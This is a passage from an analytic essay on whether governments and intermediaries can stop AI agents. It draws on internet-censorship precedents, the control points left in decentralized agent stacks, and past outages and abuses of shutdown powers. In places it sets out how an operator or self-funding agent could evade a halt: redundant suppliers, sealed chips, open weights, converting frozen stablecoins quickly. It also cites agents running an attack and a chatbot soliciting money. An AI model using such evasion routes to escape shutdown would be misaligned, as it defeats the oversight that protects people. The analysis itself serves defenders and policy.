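Even at the chosen addresses, the firewall acted on only about 26% of connections, apparently at random. This reduces the total damage and the computing needed, but it doesn't improve the share of correct blocks, since it spares banned and lawful traffic alike. Someone who connects to a banned service ten times still has a 95% chance of triggering the filter at least once, and the firewall then refuses their connections to the same server for three minutes. The same happens to a lawful user whose program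 sends random-looking traffic and connects as often.

The researchers gave their findings to the developers of anti-censorship tools, who began changing their programs in January 2022. Even with its experience and money, China therefore got only a couple of months of full effect from this method. The changes were reportedly still working in February 2023, and this form of blocking stopped in March 2023, according to a later talk by Wu. It had started two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after another political gathering, so the political calendar may have mattered as much as the technology. By the time it ended, the firewall had begun another kind of blocking, aimed at TLS traffic.

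### Telegram's company and Tor's volunteers

Telegram is a test of what a state can do about an uncooperative operator, but it is not a peer-to-peer network. Its messages pass through the company's own servers, so the company can block content far more precisely than Roskomnadzor, the Russian regulator, can. Telegram's own statistics, reported in ПРАЙМ's *Telegram за сутки заблокировал 51,7 тысячи групп и каналов* (2026), show that it had removed almost 27.7 million groups and channels that year by mid-October, and each removal left the rest of the app working. A regulator watching encrypted traffic from outside can't tell which channel a packet belongs to, so it has to block all of them or none.

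Being run by a company also helped Telegram resist blocking. Durov promised in April to keep changing the app to make its traffic harder to detect, and his company can send each change to every user. A peer-to-peer network has no central servers for a state to look for, but it may also have nobody to organise that kind of response.

Tor is a closer comparison. It passes each user's traffic through several computers that volunteers run, so no company can close an account or delete a site. Even so, Wu and colleagues recount that in 2012 both China and Ethiopia identified Tor by the unusual encryption settings its connections opened with. The Great Firewall then contacted each suspected server to check whether it responded like a Tor server. Testing servers this way before blocking them, called active probing, avoids many wrong guesses.

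Tor's lack of a central operator doesn't seem to have protected it in Russia either. On 30 April 2026, 230 of 256 OONI tests of Tor there (89.8%) showed signs of blocking, according to the censorship tracker Voidly. For Telegram, the figure that day was 87.3%. These are small samples, and some failures may be ordinary faults, but Russia was apparently blocking volunteer-run Tor about as thoroughly as Telegram, which is run by a company.

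Telegram was failing nearly all of its tests in early April, yet Mediascope's figures are compatible with a loss of only 8% of its monthly users by June. People may respond to a block by leaving the service or by finding another way in, and a test of the direct route can't distinguish between the two.

### Whether a democracy could do this

Democracies already block some services. British courts order internet providers to block pirate sites, and India restricted Telegram nationwide from 16 to 22 June 2026 over an alleged leak of exam answers (CNews' *Telegram снова появился в Google Play в Индии после временной блокировки* (2026)). India's restriction was a blunt measure that cut off every user for a week over what some had allegedly shared.

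A harmful agent network would be harder to single out than Telegram. Agents mostly exchange messages as encrypted web traffic, so to an internet provider, an agent hiring a translator looks much like its owner shopping online. The rules that Wu and colleagues uncovered would let such messages through, because they exempt anything that looks like web traffic.

A government could try a stricter filter that guesses which connections are harmful from the timing and size of their messages. Suppose 100 of every 10 million web connections belong to the harmful network. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.6% of the others would also cut off about 60,000 lawful connections, or more than 600 for each harmful one it blocks. Many of these would belong to lawful agents, whose traffic looks most like the harmful network's. Blocking addresses would be more precise if the network depended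 on a few servers of its own. But if its members rent machines from the same cloud companies as everyone else, blocking their addresses would also cut off lawful services, as it did when Roskomnadzor tried to block Telegram in 2018.

The block would also work less well on agents than on people, since agents don't lose patience with a slow or failing connection. If some providers don't filter properly, a single agent using one of those providers can pass messages to the rest of its group.

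Even a perfect block would do little to stop the invoice fraud described earlier. If the fraudster is abroad, his invoices reach British businesses by ordinary email, which the block doesn't affect. If he is in Britain and runs his own model at home, he loses only his translator.

A government also could not improvise a block during an attack. Russia began installing its inspection equipment in 2020 and took until 2026 to make Telegram unreachable on most networks. A democracy wanting the same ability would have to put such equipment into its providers' networks years in advance. In Russia, Mediazona explains, the equipment works alongside the system that gives the FSB access to people's communications, and many voters in a democracy would worry about a similar arrangement.

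A lasting block on agent traffic in general would therefore probably do more damage than a democracy would accept, at least to stop fraud. A block of a few hours is easier to justify if agents are attacking something like the power grid, because broken shopping sites do much less harm than such an attack. But if the filter also took down card payments or hospital systems, it would make the emergency worse.

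In that case, it would be less disruptive to block connections at the victim's end. The grid's operator could refuse every connection to its control systems except those on a list it had approved beforehand. Russian regions restrict everyone's mobile internet in much the same way, but here only the organisation under attack would lose connections.

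## Control points that remain in decentralized agent systems

A government that can't block an agent network from outside can still try to cut off what the agents need to run. Even without a central server, each agent needs a model, a machine, an internet connection and usually money, all of which someone has to supply. Whether cutting off a supplier stops an agent depends mostly on how easily the agent can find another.

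### Six layers

For each of their six layers, Hu and Rong give examples that range from products that a single company controls to ones that nobody does. An operator who moves to the decentralized end of a layer escapes the most convenient halt but usually leaves a weaker one in place:

| Layer | Who can halt a centralized version | What an operator can use instead | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
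| Weights | The company that hosts the model | A downloaded open-weight model | Delete the download page, which leaves existing copies |
| Training | The owner of the data centre | A home computer, or many volunteers' machines | Little, once someone has a trained copy |
| Computing | The cloud company | A machine at home, or one hired on an open market | Switch off each machine separately |
| Harness | The platform that runs it | Open-source software that anyone can alter | Almost nothing |
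| Identity | The company that checked the customer's papers | A pseudonym | Refuse to deal with unidentified agents |
| Ownership | The owner | Shared control, or code that nobody can override | Persuade the group, or change the whole blockchain |

### Models and the hardware they need

A company that hosts a model can cut a customer off completely, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can do that with a model whose weights are public. Even if a site such as Hugging Face deletes its copy, other people may already have downloaded the model, altered it and published their own versions, which Hu and Rong say happens within days.

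Halting training doesn't affect an agent that already has its model, though it could delay a better one. Training is also getting harder to halt. Hu and Rong cite two models, INTELLECT-2 (32 billion parameters) and Covenant-72B (72 billion), that were trained over the internet on machines whose owners didn't need to trust each other. Both are still much smaller than the largest open-weight models, which have about a trillion parameters. But one person can fine-tune an existing open-weight model on a single graphics chip at home without any cloud company knowing.

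Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but how much this limits an operator depends on the task. Hugging Face was able to analyse the July attack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code behind the Fable 5 suspension, so an open-weight model would only have to match Haiku to do the same. But some of OpenAI's most capable models carried out the July attack itself. An operator who needs that level of skill and loses access to every hosted model has to wait for an open one to catch up, which gives defenders time to fix their systems.

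Hardware is another limit. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Hu and Rong mention a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, its weights need 13.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes at the same precision, or at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory it uses while running. A few desktop computers with very large memories can also run such a model, but slowly.

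The Mac Mini would probably be enough for the invoice fraudster. Running hundreds of agents at once on a trillion-parameter model would require many specialised chips, which the operator would probably rent. The company that owned the chips could then switch them off.

### Machines that their owners can't see into

An operator banned by the big cloud companies can try an open market for computing power. Hu and Rong name Akash and io.net, where anyone can offer or hire computing power and software matches the two sides. No company decides who may take part, but each machine still has an owner who can unplug it.

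Phala, another network of this kind, uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed sections of a chip. Even the machine's administrator can't read or alter what runs inside them. The administrator can still turn the machine off, but can't tell a fraudulent agent from an honest one. If police learned from another source which machine an agent was using, they could ask the machine's owner to disconnect it. The agent could then restart elsewhere if its keys and memory had survived.

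A sealed chip can also produce a proof that it is running the expected program. People who deal with the agent rely on the chip's manufacturer to vouch for that proof. If the manufacturer stopped vouching for a particular machine, the program would keep running, but they would have less reason to trust the agent with their money.

### Identity and ownership

An identity system can stop an agent only if others refuse to deal with agents that fail its checks. ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard described earlier, records each agent's identity and reviews, which are meant to help others decide whether to deal with it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people used the standard on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

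Xiong and colleagues found the reviews almost useless as a guide. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like fake accounts under common control. Submitting a false review typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. Scores also have almost no limits. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review with a score of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The standard's designers warn against simple averages and expect other services to filter out bad reviewers, but according to the paper, those services don't exist yet.

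A rule that denied work to badly rated agents would therefore do little to stop a fraudster, who could buy good ratings for a few cents. The rule would also let him cheaply ruin an honest competitor with bad ratings. Because identities are transferable tokens, he might also buy one that already has a good record.

Ownership matters more for a halt. A sole owner who holds an agent's keys can stop it at once, and a group that shares control can do so if enough members agree. When nobody has an override, the only remaining option is to ask the people who run the blockchain to intervene. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point to a precedent in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that lost a large sum to an attacker in 2016. Most of the network agreed to change the blockchain's records to return the money, but some refused and kept the old version going as a separate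 currency. A community might do this once or twice after a disaster, but probably not for every fraudulent agent.

### Names, connections and app stores

Agents that offer services usually need an address where others can reach them. If that address uses an ordinary domain name, the registrar can suspend the name, and anyone who relies on it loses contact with the agent. The operator can buy another name within minutes, but then has to tell the agent's customers. Some agents instead use names recorded on a blockchain, which no registrar can suspend.

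Each agent registered under ERC-8004 is supposed to have a file that describes it and lists its services. On Base, 27% of agents keep this file on an ordinary website, where the hosting company can delete it, and only 5% use IPFS, a file network with no central server. On BNB Smart Chain, 81% put the whole file in the blockchain record. Nobody can remove that file, but its list of services is useful only while the servers that provide them are running. The KimWolf botnet had the same weakness when its operators put its directory on Ethereum.

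The company that connects a machine to the internet can also cut it off. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that network companies can't judge encrypted traffic by its content. This makes harmful agents hard for them to find, but they can still disconnect a customer whom police have identified. Disconnection completely cuts off a machine that has only one connection. However, the operator of a home machine might get back online through a mobile phone, and an agent on rented machines can move to one that uses another provider.

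App stores matter much less, because an agent on a server doesn't need an app. Apple and Google could remove an app that people use to talk to the agent or send it money, but people could use a website instead.

An agent that makes money from public attention depends more on social media. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its supporters then launched a cryptocurrency whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. X could have suspended the account at any time, and Truth Terminal would then have kept its Bitcoin but lost its main way of reaching the people who were making it rich.

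### Payments and frozen coins

Card payments don't suit agents that buy things for a few cents, because the fixed fee can exceed the price. Many instead use x402, a protocol that lets a website charge for a single request. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady value, such as one dollar). An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain.

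Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026. All were in the stablecoin USDC and went through 21 known facilitators. A government could contact 21 businesses in a day, though that is more than the three banks that handled most payments for spam. The researchers identified payments by looking for those facilitators, so they don't know how many agents pay in other ways. If one facilitator refuses an agent, the agent can also try another.

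Circle, which issues USDC, has stronger control than the facilitators because it can freeze the coins at any address. The agent keeps its key but can't move the frozen coins, whichever facilitator it uses. Although nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, as Qu and colleagues point out, an issuer can make some of its contents unusable.

An agent can avoid a freeze by holding Bitcoin or ether, Ethereum's own currency, since neither has an issuer. But the agent then has to find sellers who accept them, and a fall in their price could leave it unable to pay for its server. If the agent holds stablecoins, the issuer has to freeze them before the agent exchanges them for something else. An exchange can take less than a minute, so a freeze works best against an agent that doesn't know anyone is looking for it.

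### How independent registered agents are

Registration figures overstate the number of working decentralized agents. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 registrations on the three blockchains they studied. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. That is about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, and some of the listed services may not work.

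A working agent with a blockchain identity may still depend on a hosted model and an ordinary cloud server. According to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), the blockchain records leave service addresses and operating details to files kept elsewhere. The main fields in those files cover what an agent offers and how to reach or pay it, but not which model it uses or where it runs. The number of registrations therefore doesn't measure how many agents operate without the usual model and cloud providers.

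Some agents with blockchain identities still run on cloud machines, including those registered by Purr-Fect Claw, a large registrant on BNB Smart Chain. Qu and colleagues expect even self-sovereign agents to buy access to models and cloud servers. They name two services that already sell model access for cryptocurrency, and say some cloud services are starting to accept it too. Paying in cryptocurrency lets an agent do without a bank account, but the seller can still refuse to serve the agent.

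Ownership is also concentrated. The top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. Some of these wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people, such as Nookplot, which created 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them. Others may belong to a single owner with thousands of agents. If police could find that owner, they might be able to halt all the agents at once.

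### Replacing one supplier with another

In USA Today, Thinh Nguyen gives the example of a harness that loses access to one model and calls the next. Servers, mailboxes and payment accounts can be replaced in the same way. Switching models is particularly easy because the harness holds the agent's instructions and memory. If one company refuses a request, the harness can send the same text to another company's model, which can continue where the first stopped. The new model may be less capable, or may also refuse.

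A simple calculation shows how much spare suppliers help. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the invoice fraudster needs four things (a model, a machine, a mailbox and a way to get paid) and defenders have a 50% chance of cutting off any one supplier. With only one supplier of each, the fraud continues only if all four attempts fail. If he has several suppliers for a need, defenders have to cut off all of them. With *n* needs, *k* suppliers for each and a probability *p* of cutting off each supplier,

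chance of a halt = 1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ⁿ

| The fraudster's arrangement | Calculation | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier for each need | 1 − 0.5⁴ | 94% |
| Three suppliers for each need | 1 − (1 − 0.5³)⁴ | 41% |
| Three suppliers for three needs, one for the fourth | 1 − (1 − 0.5³)³ × 0.5 | 67% |
| Model and machine at home, one mailbox, one way to get paid | 1 − 0.5² | 75% |
| Model and machine at home, three mailboxes, three ways to get paid | 1 − (1 − 0.5³)² | 23% |

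The last two rows assume that nobody can reach the machine at home.

In the second row, the fraudster depends on companies for everything but still has a better than even chance of carrying on, which supports Hu and Rong's argument that partial decentralization in several layers has a cumulative effect. But they also write in *Sovereign Agents* that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer. In the third row, the fraudster has spare models, machines and mailboxes but only one way to get paid, and the chance of a halt rises from 41% to 67%. Defenders should therefore look for whatever an agent would find hardest to replace.

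The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but suppliers often fail together. Three American model companies might all obey the same order. An agent might also reach three models through one reseller, such as OpenRouter, and lose them all when the reseller closes its account. If the suppliers for each need always fail together, having three instead of one doesn't help, and the chance of a halt returns to 94%. An operator who chooses suppliers in countries that don't cooperate will bring that chance closer to 41%.

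Timing matters as well, because defenders have to cut off all the suppliers of one need before the agent finds another.

### Reducing the use of Tornado Cash

Intermediaries can make a service much less useful even if nobody can switch it off. Tornado Cash pools many people's cryptocurrency and pays it out again, so outsiders can't easily connect a sender with a recipient. It consists of programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody, including its founders, can remove.

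The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, and its use fell sharply because other businesses complied. But two studies that Hu and Rong cite, one by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that its programs remained intact, so people could still use them directly. The service probably also became worse at hiding money, since a payment is easier to trace when there are fewer others to hide it among. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, after an appeals court ruled that it couldn't treat code that nobody can change as someone's property.

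Hu and Fangting expect the same kind of control over agents that nobody can switch off. Websites would stop listing these agents, stablecoin issuers would freeze their money, and data services would refuse their requests. The paper calls this "quarantine rather than culling".

Quarantine could, however, shut down an AI agent. Tornado Cash costs almost nothing to keep running, because the thousands of computers that run Ethereum store its programs anyway and its users pay a fee for each transaction. A large AI model is far too big to run on all those computers, so an agent needs particular machines and has to keep paying for them unless somebody provides them free. If intermediaries cut off its income, the agent will eventually stop.

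Hu and Fangting object that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die, because anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money. Their paper is speculative fiction about a technical standard from 2035, and this claim applies better to a wallet than to a model. A wallet can sit unused indefinitely, but the owner of a rented machine can wipe the agent's memory when the payments stop. Sending money later would then revive the agent only if somebody had kept a copy.

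### Whether anyone can stop Spore.fun

Hu and Rong's main example of agents that nobody can stop is Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024. Each agent begins by issuing its own cryptocurrency token to raise money. It holds its keys on Phala's sealed machines, pays for its own computing and runs social media accounts. When the total value of its token passes a set threshold, it can produce offspring that differ from it in random ways, such as how often they post or how they word their prompts. According to Hu and Rong, the system has produced five generations.

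Hu and Rong write that even the people who deployed these agents can't inspect them, take their money or shut them down. That is plausible, since the deployers don't have the keys, but other people might still be able to stop the agents. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong say that such agents depend on token markets for funding, outside providers for computing and blockchains for coordination. The owners of Phala's machines could switch them off, although the seal would make it hard to tell which machines run the agents. Social media companies could suspend the agents' accounts, which would probably reduce demand for the agents' tokens.

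It is also unclear which models the agents use. Hu and Rong describe the models as open-weight but name only ElizaOS, a harness that can call a hosted model just as easily. The company behind a hosted model could cut the agents off.

Hu and Fangting cite an earlier study of Spore.fun in which some agents survived market pressure and others died out. Nobody ordered the agents that died out to stop, but their extinction suggests that self-funding agents depend heavily on people who want to buy what they sell.

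Most of this evidence comes from Hu and his co-authors, so an independent test would be more convincing. Researchers could ask Phala, the social media companies and the main token exchanges to act against one agent on the same day, then see whether it came back. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the people who launched the agents have given up their own power to stop them.

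### What still holds self-sovereign agents back

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but describe several obstacles. Besides the low success rate on freelance projects mentioned earlier, they point out that no benchmark measures both an agent's earnings and its spending, so it is hard to tell how close agents are to supporting themselves. Existing examples mostly rely on selling a single novelty cryptocurrency, and a platform could end that business by changing its rules.

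The payments counted by Jin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much honest work pays. In one month, 84,314 sellers received 11.64 million payments totaling $639,049, or about $7.60 per seller. At $1 an hour, the low price that Qu and colleagues quote, running a model continuously for 30 days would cost $720. All the money in the study would therefore have kept fewer than 900 such agents running, with nothing left for other costs. Some sellers surely earned far more than the average, some may not have been agents, and agents can earn money in other ways. Still, this market was much too small to support a large population of self-sovereign agents.

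Long jobs are another obstacle, because an agent tends to treat its own earlier output as correct and build on its mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its errors, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Qu and colleagues described this problem in April 2026, and it may already be less serious than they thought. In July, OpenAI's agents kept up a complicated attack on Hugging Face for several days without anyone directing them, although many agents were involved and OpenAI was paying for the computing.

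A self-sovereign agent also has to adapt when websites change or its business stops making money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that changes its own instructions or code can damage its existing abilities. When this happens to an ordinary agent, its developer can restore an earlier version. A self-sovereign agent would have to notice and repair the damage itself, possibly using the part it had damaged.

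An agent could overcome the financial obstacle through crime long before it overcame the technical ones. If one business paid a fake invoice for $2,000, the money would pay to run the $1-an-hour model for almost three months. But the agent would first have to receive the money through a bank or exchange and convert it into something its suppliers accept. If the bank or exchange spotted the fraud in time, it could block the money and leave the agent unable to pay for its next month of computing.

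## How central shutdown powers fail and are misused

A bank that freezes a fraudulent agent's money is using its control point as intended, but control points can also fail by accident, and attackers can break into them. Governments can use them for purposes other than safety, or they can pressure the private companies that run them. All four have happened since 2024, mostly to systems unrelated to AI agents.

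### Accidents at CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the company that later led the Sality takedown, crashed millions of its customers' computers. Its security software receives frequent small updates that help it recognise new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checks these updates let a faulty one through, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. About 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

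Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage was so disruptive because many of these devices belonged to organizations that run critical services.

The October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began in the program that keeps its internet addresses up to date, even though AWS ran three independent copies of it as backup. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left a major database service in Virginia with no address. AWS restored the address in less than three hours, but services that relied on the database kept failing, and the outage lasted about fourteen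 and a half hours.

The internet-testing company Ookla counted more than 17 million user reports of problems worldwide during the AWS outage, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). The messaging app Signal stopped working for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). Signal's encryption prevents companies in between from reading messages, but the app still needed Amazon to deliver them. A peer-to-peer agent network could have the same weakness if most of its members rented machines from one cloud company.

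On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare more than doubled the length of a file it sends to every machine in its network. The software that routes traffic could not handle the longer file and crashed. Cloudflare (2025) reported that most traffic was flowing again after about three hours and that everything was working after nearly six. Its engineers had at first suspected an attack, possibly by the Aisuru botnet.

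These three outages were accidents in shared infrastructure, not failures of shutdown switches, but they show how much can stop when many organizations depend on one supplier, and how quickly a mistake spreads through a system that can change every machine at once. An emergency stop needs the same speed. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both promised to test system-wide changes on a small share of machines first, but doing the same with a stop order would give a harmful agent more time on the rest.

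A kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. While protecting customers against a newly discovered flaw, the company used the switch to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch had helped in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule before, and doing so exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. A company with a kill switch for agents should therefore test it on every kind of agent it might need to stop.

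An AI company should check what its shutdown switch depends on. During Cloudflare's November outage, most customers couldn't log in to its control panel because the login page relied on a service that had failed. An AI company that ran its shutdown controls on the same system as its agents could lose those controls when it needed them.

Automatic halts can also shut down healthy systems. During the AWS outage, a program that takes faulty machines out of service began removing healthy ones, and engineers had to switch off part of it. AWS is now limiting how much capacity the program can remove. A similar limit could stop a faulty monitor from suspending every agent a company hosts.

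### An attack on wiretap systems

A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone and internet companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept a customer's communications. A law requiring AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability would be similar in that it would also make private companies build something for the government's use.

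Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The hackers may have spent months inside the systems that carry out wiretap requests. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later confirmed in a joint statement that hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The hackers also stole call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

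The joint statement doesn't say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Officials told reporters in December 2024 that they thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, not only access to the surveillance programs (Fortune (2024)). So the case shows that intruders can reach the data a mandated access point produces, but not that they got in through it.

The information they copied could still be very useful, since Chinese intelligence might learn from a list of wiretap targets which of its spies the FBI was watching. An intruder could likewise benefit from a shutdown system without shutting anything down, because operators who saw their AI accounts on a government's list of planned suspensions would know to move.

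The government's own systems may be vulnerable too. *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI found a suspected intrusion on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. It was unclear whether Salt Typhoon was involved. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government was warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the national phone networks had created a "perilous" situation.

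A wiretap has to work without its target noticing, which also helps an intruder go unnoticed, whereas a shutdown is obvious as soon as anyone uses it. The company could then start to reverse the shutdown, but an attacker who waited for an emergency could still harm a hospital within an hour.

### How governments use internet shutdowns

Access Now, a digital rights group, defines an internet shutdown as someone intentionally making the internet or electronic communications unusable, or nearly so, for a particular population or place. This can range from blocking one messaging app to cutting off a whole country. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest annual total the group has recorded. The previous record was 304, in 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating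 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026), which also reports that armed conflict was the most common trigger for the third year in a row.

A nationwide internet blackout in Tanzania lasted five days during the October 2025 elections. Access Now reports that election observers publicly condemned it, the first time they had done so over a shutdown. A month earlier, Cloudflare recorded a complete loss of internet connections across Afghanistan, which disrupted banks, schools and the government's own services.

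The total depends heavily on the definition of a shutdown. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries over roughly the same period. At least 95 of Access Now's 313 shutdowns were in Myanmar, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*, and about three-quarters of the world's countries had none.

Internet shutdowns have spread well beyond a few dictatorships. The Wire reports that the number of countries with shutdowns rose from 28 in 2016 to 52 in 2025, and that the seven newcomers in 2025 included Lithuania and the United States. Shutdowns are practical because internet providers are fairly few and need government permission to operate. If journalists and opposition parties come to rely on agents from a few AI companies, a government that can give those companies orders might be tempted to have the agents halted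 just before an election.

### Pressure on Anthropic and Microsoft

A government can also pressure a private operator by threatening its business. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the designation required military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. It also put a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

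Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. One of the contradictions she pointed out, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, was that days before calling Anthropic a risk to national security, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force the company to supply its technology.

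A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, in a separate case about a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude so that it wouldn't perform military tasks, whatever the company's motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Anthropic said it was considering whether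 to seek further review.

The designation was a decision about government purchasing, and nobody used it to shut down a model. But it shows how much a government can threaten a company that holds a control point. Anthropic could afford six months in court, but a smaller company might have given in. Such a company might also suspend an inconvenient customer if an official asked informally.

The Pentagon worried that a supplier might stop serving it, and some Europeans have the same fear about American companies. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

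Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both claims can be true, since one concerns a single person and the other the whole organization, but Microsoft's statement doesn't identify who switched off the account. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

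US sanctions generally forbid American companies from providing services to the people they name, so the government didn't have to send Microsoft an order about Khan's email. A law requiring officials to publish and justify their shutdown orders would not have covered this case.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the failures

Nobody knows how much damage the Hugging Face attack would have done if OpenAI had been unable to stop its agents, or how much fraud companies prevent when they close accounts. But we can calculate when a halt is worthwhile. Suppose the threat is real with probability *q*, and a halt does harm *C* to lawful users but prevents harm *B* if the threat is real. The halt does more good than harm on average if *q* is greater than *C*/*B*.

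| Halt | Cost to lawful users | Harm it could prevent | How likely the threat must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a popular model for a day | $50 million | $1 billion attack on a power grid | More than 5% |
| Shut down the same model for a day | $50 million | $1 million invoice fraud | Never worthwhile |
| Suspend one account for a day | $1,000 | $1 million invoice fraud | More than 0.1% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a power's scope matters. A society that gave up every central power to halt agents would avoid the dangerous shutdowns in the first two rows, but it would also lose the low-risk suspensions in the last. It would have to rely on slower methods, like those police used against Sality.

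The calculation assumes that whoever orders the halt cares about lawful users. An official who wants to punish a critic or win an election may see harm to those users as a benefit, so more accurate threat estimates wouldn't help. Legal limits have to address that problem.

### What legal limits have achieved

Courts restrained the government in the Anthropic case, but the first order came 27 days after the designation, longer than the entire Fable 5 suspension. A court could still prevent a long abuse or deter officials who expect to lose, but it can do nothing about an intruder. American police normally need a judge's permission for a wiretap, and that requirement didn't stop the Salt Typhoon hackers.

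Written reasons made Judge Lin's job easier, because one of the Pentagon's memos cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a ground for raising its risk level. Companies already publish such explanations after accidents. Cloudflare, for example, published a detailed account of its November outage the day it happened. The Commerce Department, however, never published its order against Fable 5.

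Narrow orders do less damage than broad ones, even when the reasons for them are bad. The February measures tried to cut Anthropic off from companies across the defence industry, while the September ruling left the Pentagon with control over its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, so Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

In 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled that the authorities must publish orders to suspend the internet and could not suspend it indefinitely. The government then limited each order to 15 days. Even so, Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024, more than in any other country except Myanmar. Officials can issue a new order when the old one expires, as the state of Manipur did repeatedly in 2023. An expiry date would probably work better if only a court or parliament could renew the order.

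All of these limits depend on officials obeying courts, so they offer a good deal of protection in the United States and much less in Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021.

### Capture inside decentralized networks

Supporters of decentralized networks hope to avoid capture, in which someone gains power over a control point and uses it for purposes it wasn't built for. If no company is in charge, a government has nobody obvious to threaten. But these networks still depend on people who maintain the software, run the largest machines and vote on changes, and each of these groups has been captured or pressured.

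Shared software is often maintained by a few volunteers. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024 that person added a hidden way to break into machines running it. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. If most agents on a network ran the same software, a maintainer like this could take over a large share of them with one update. A government could also pressure a volunteer, who would have far less money for lawyers than Anthropic.

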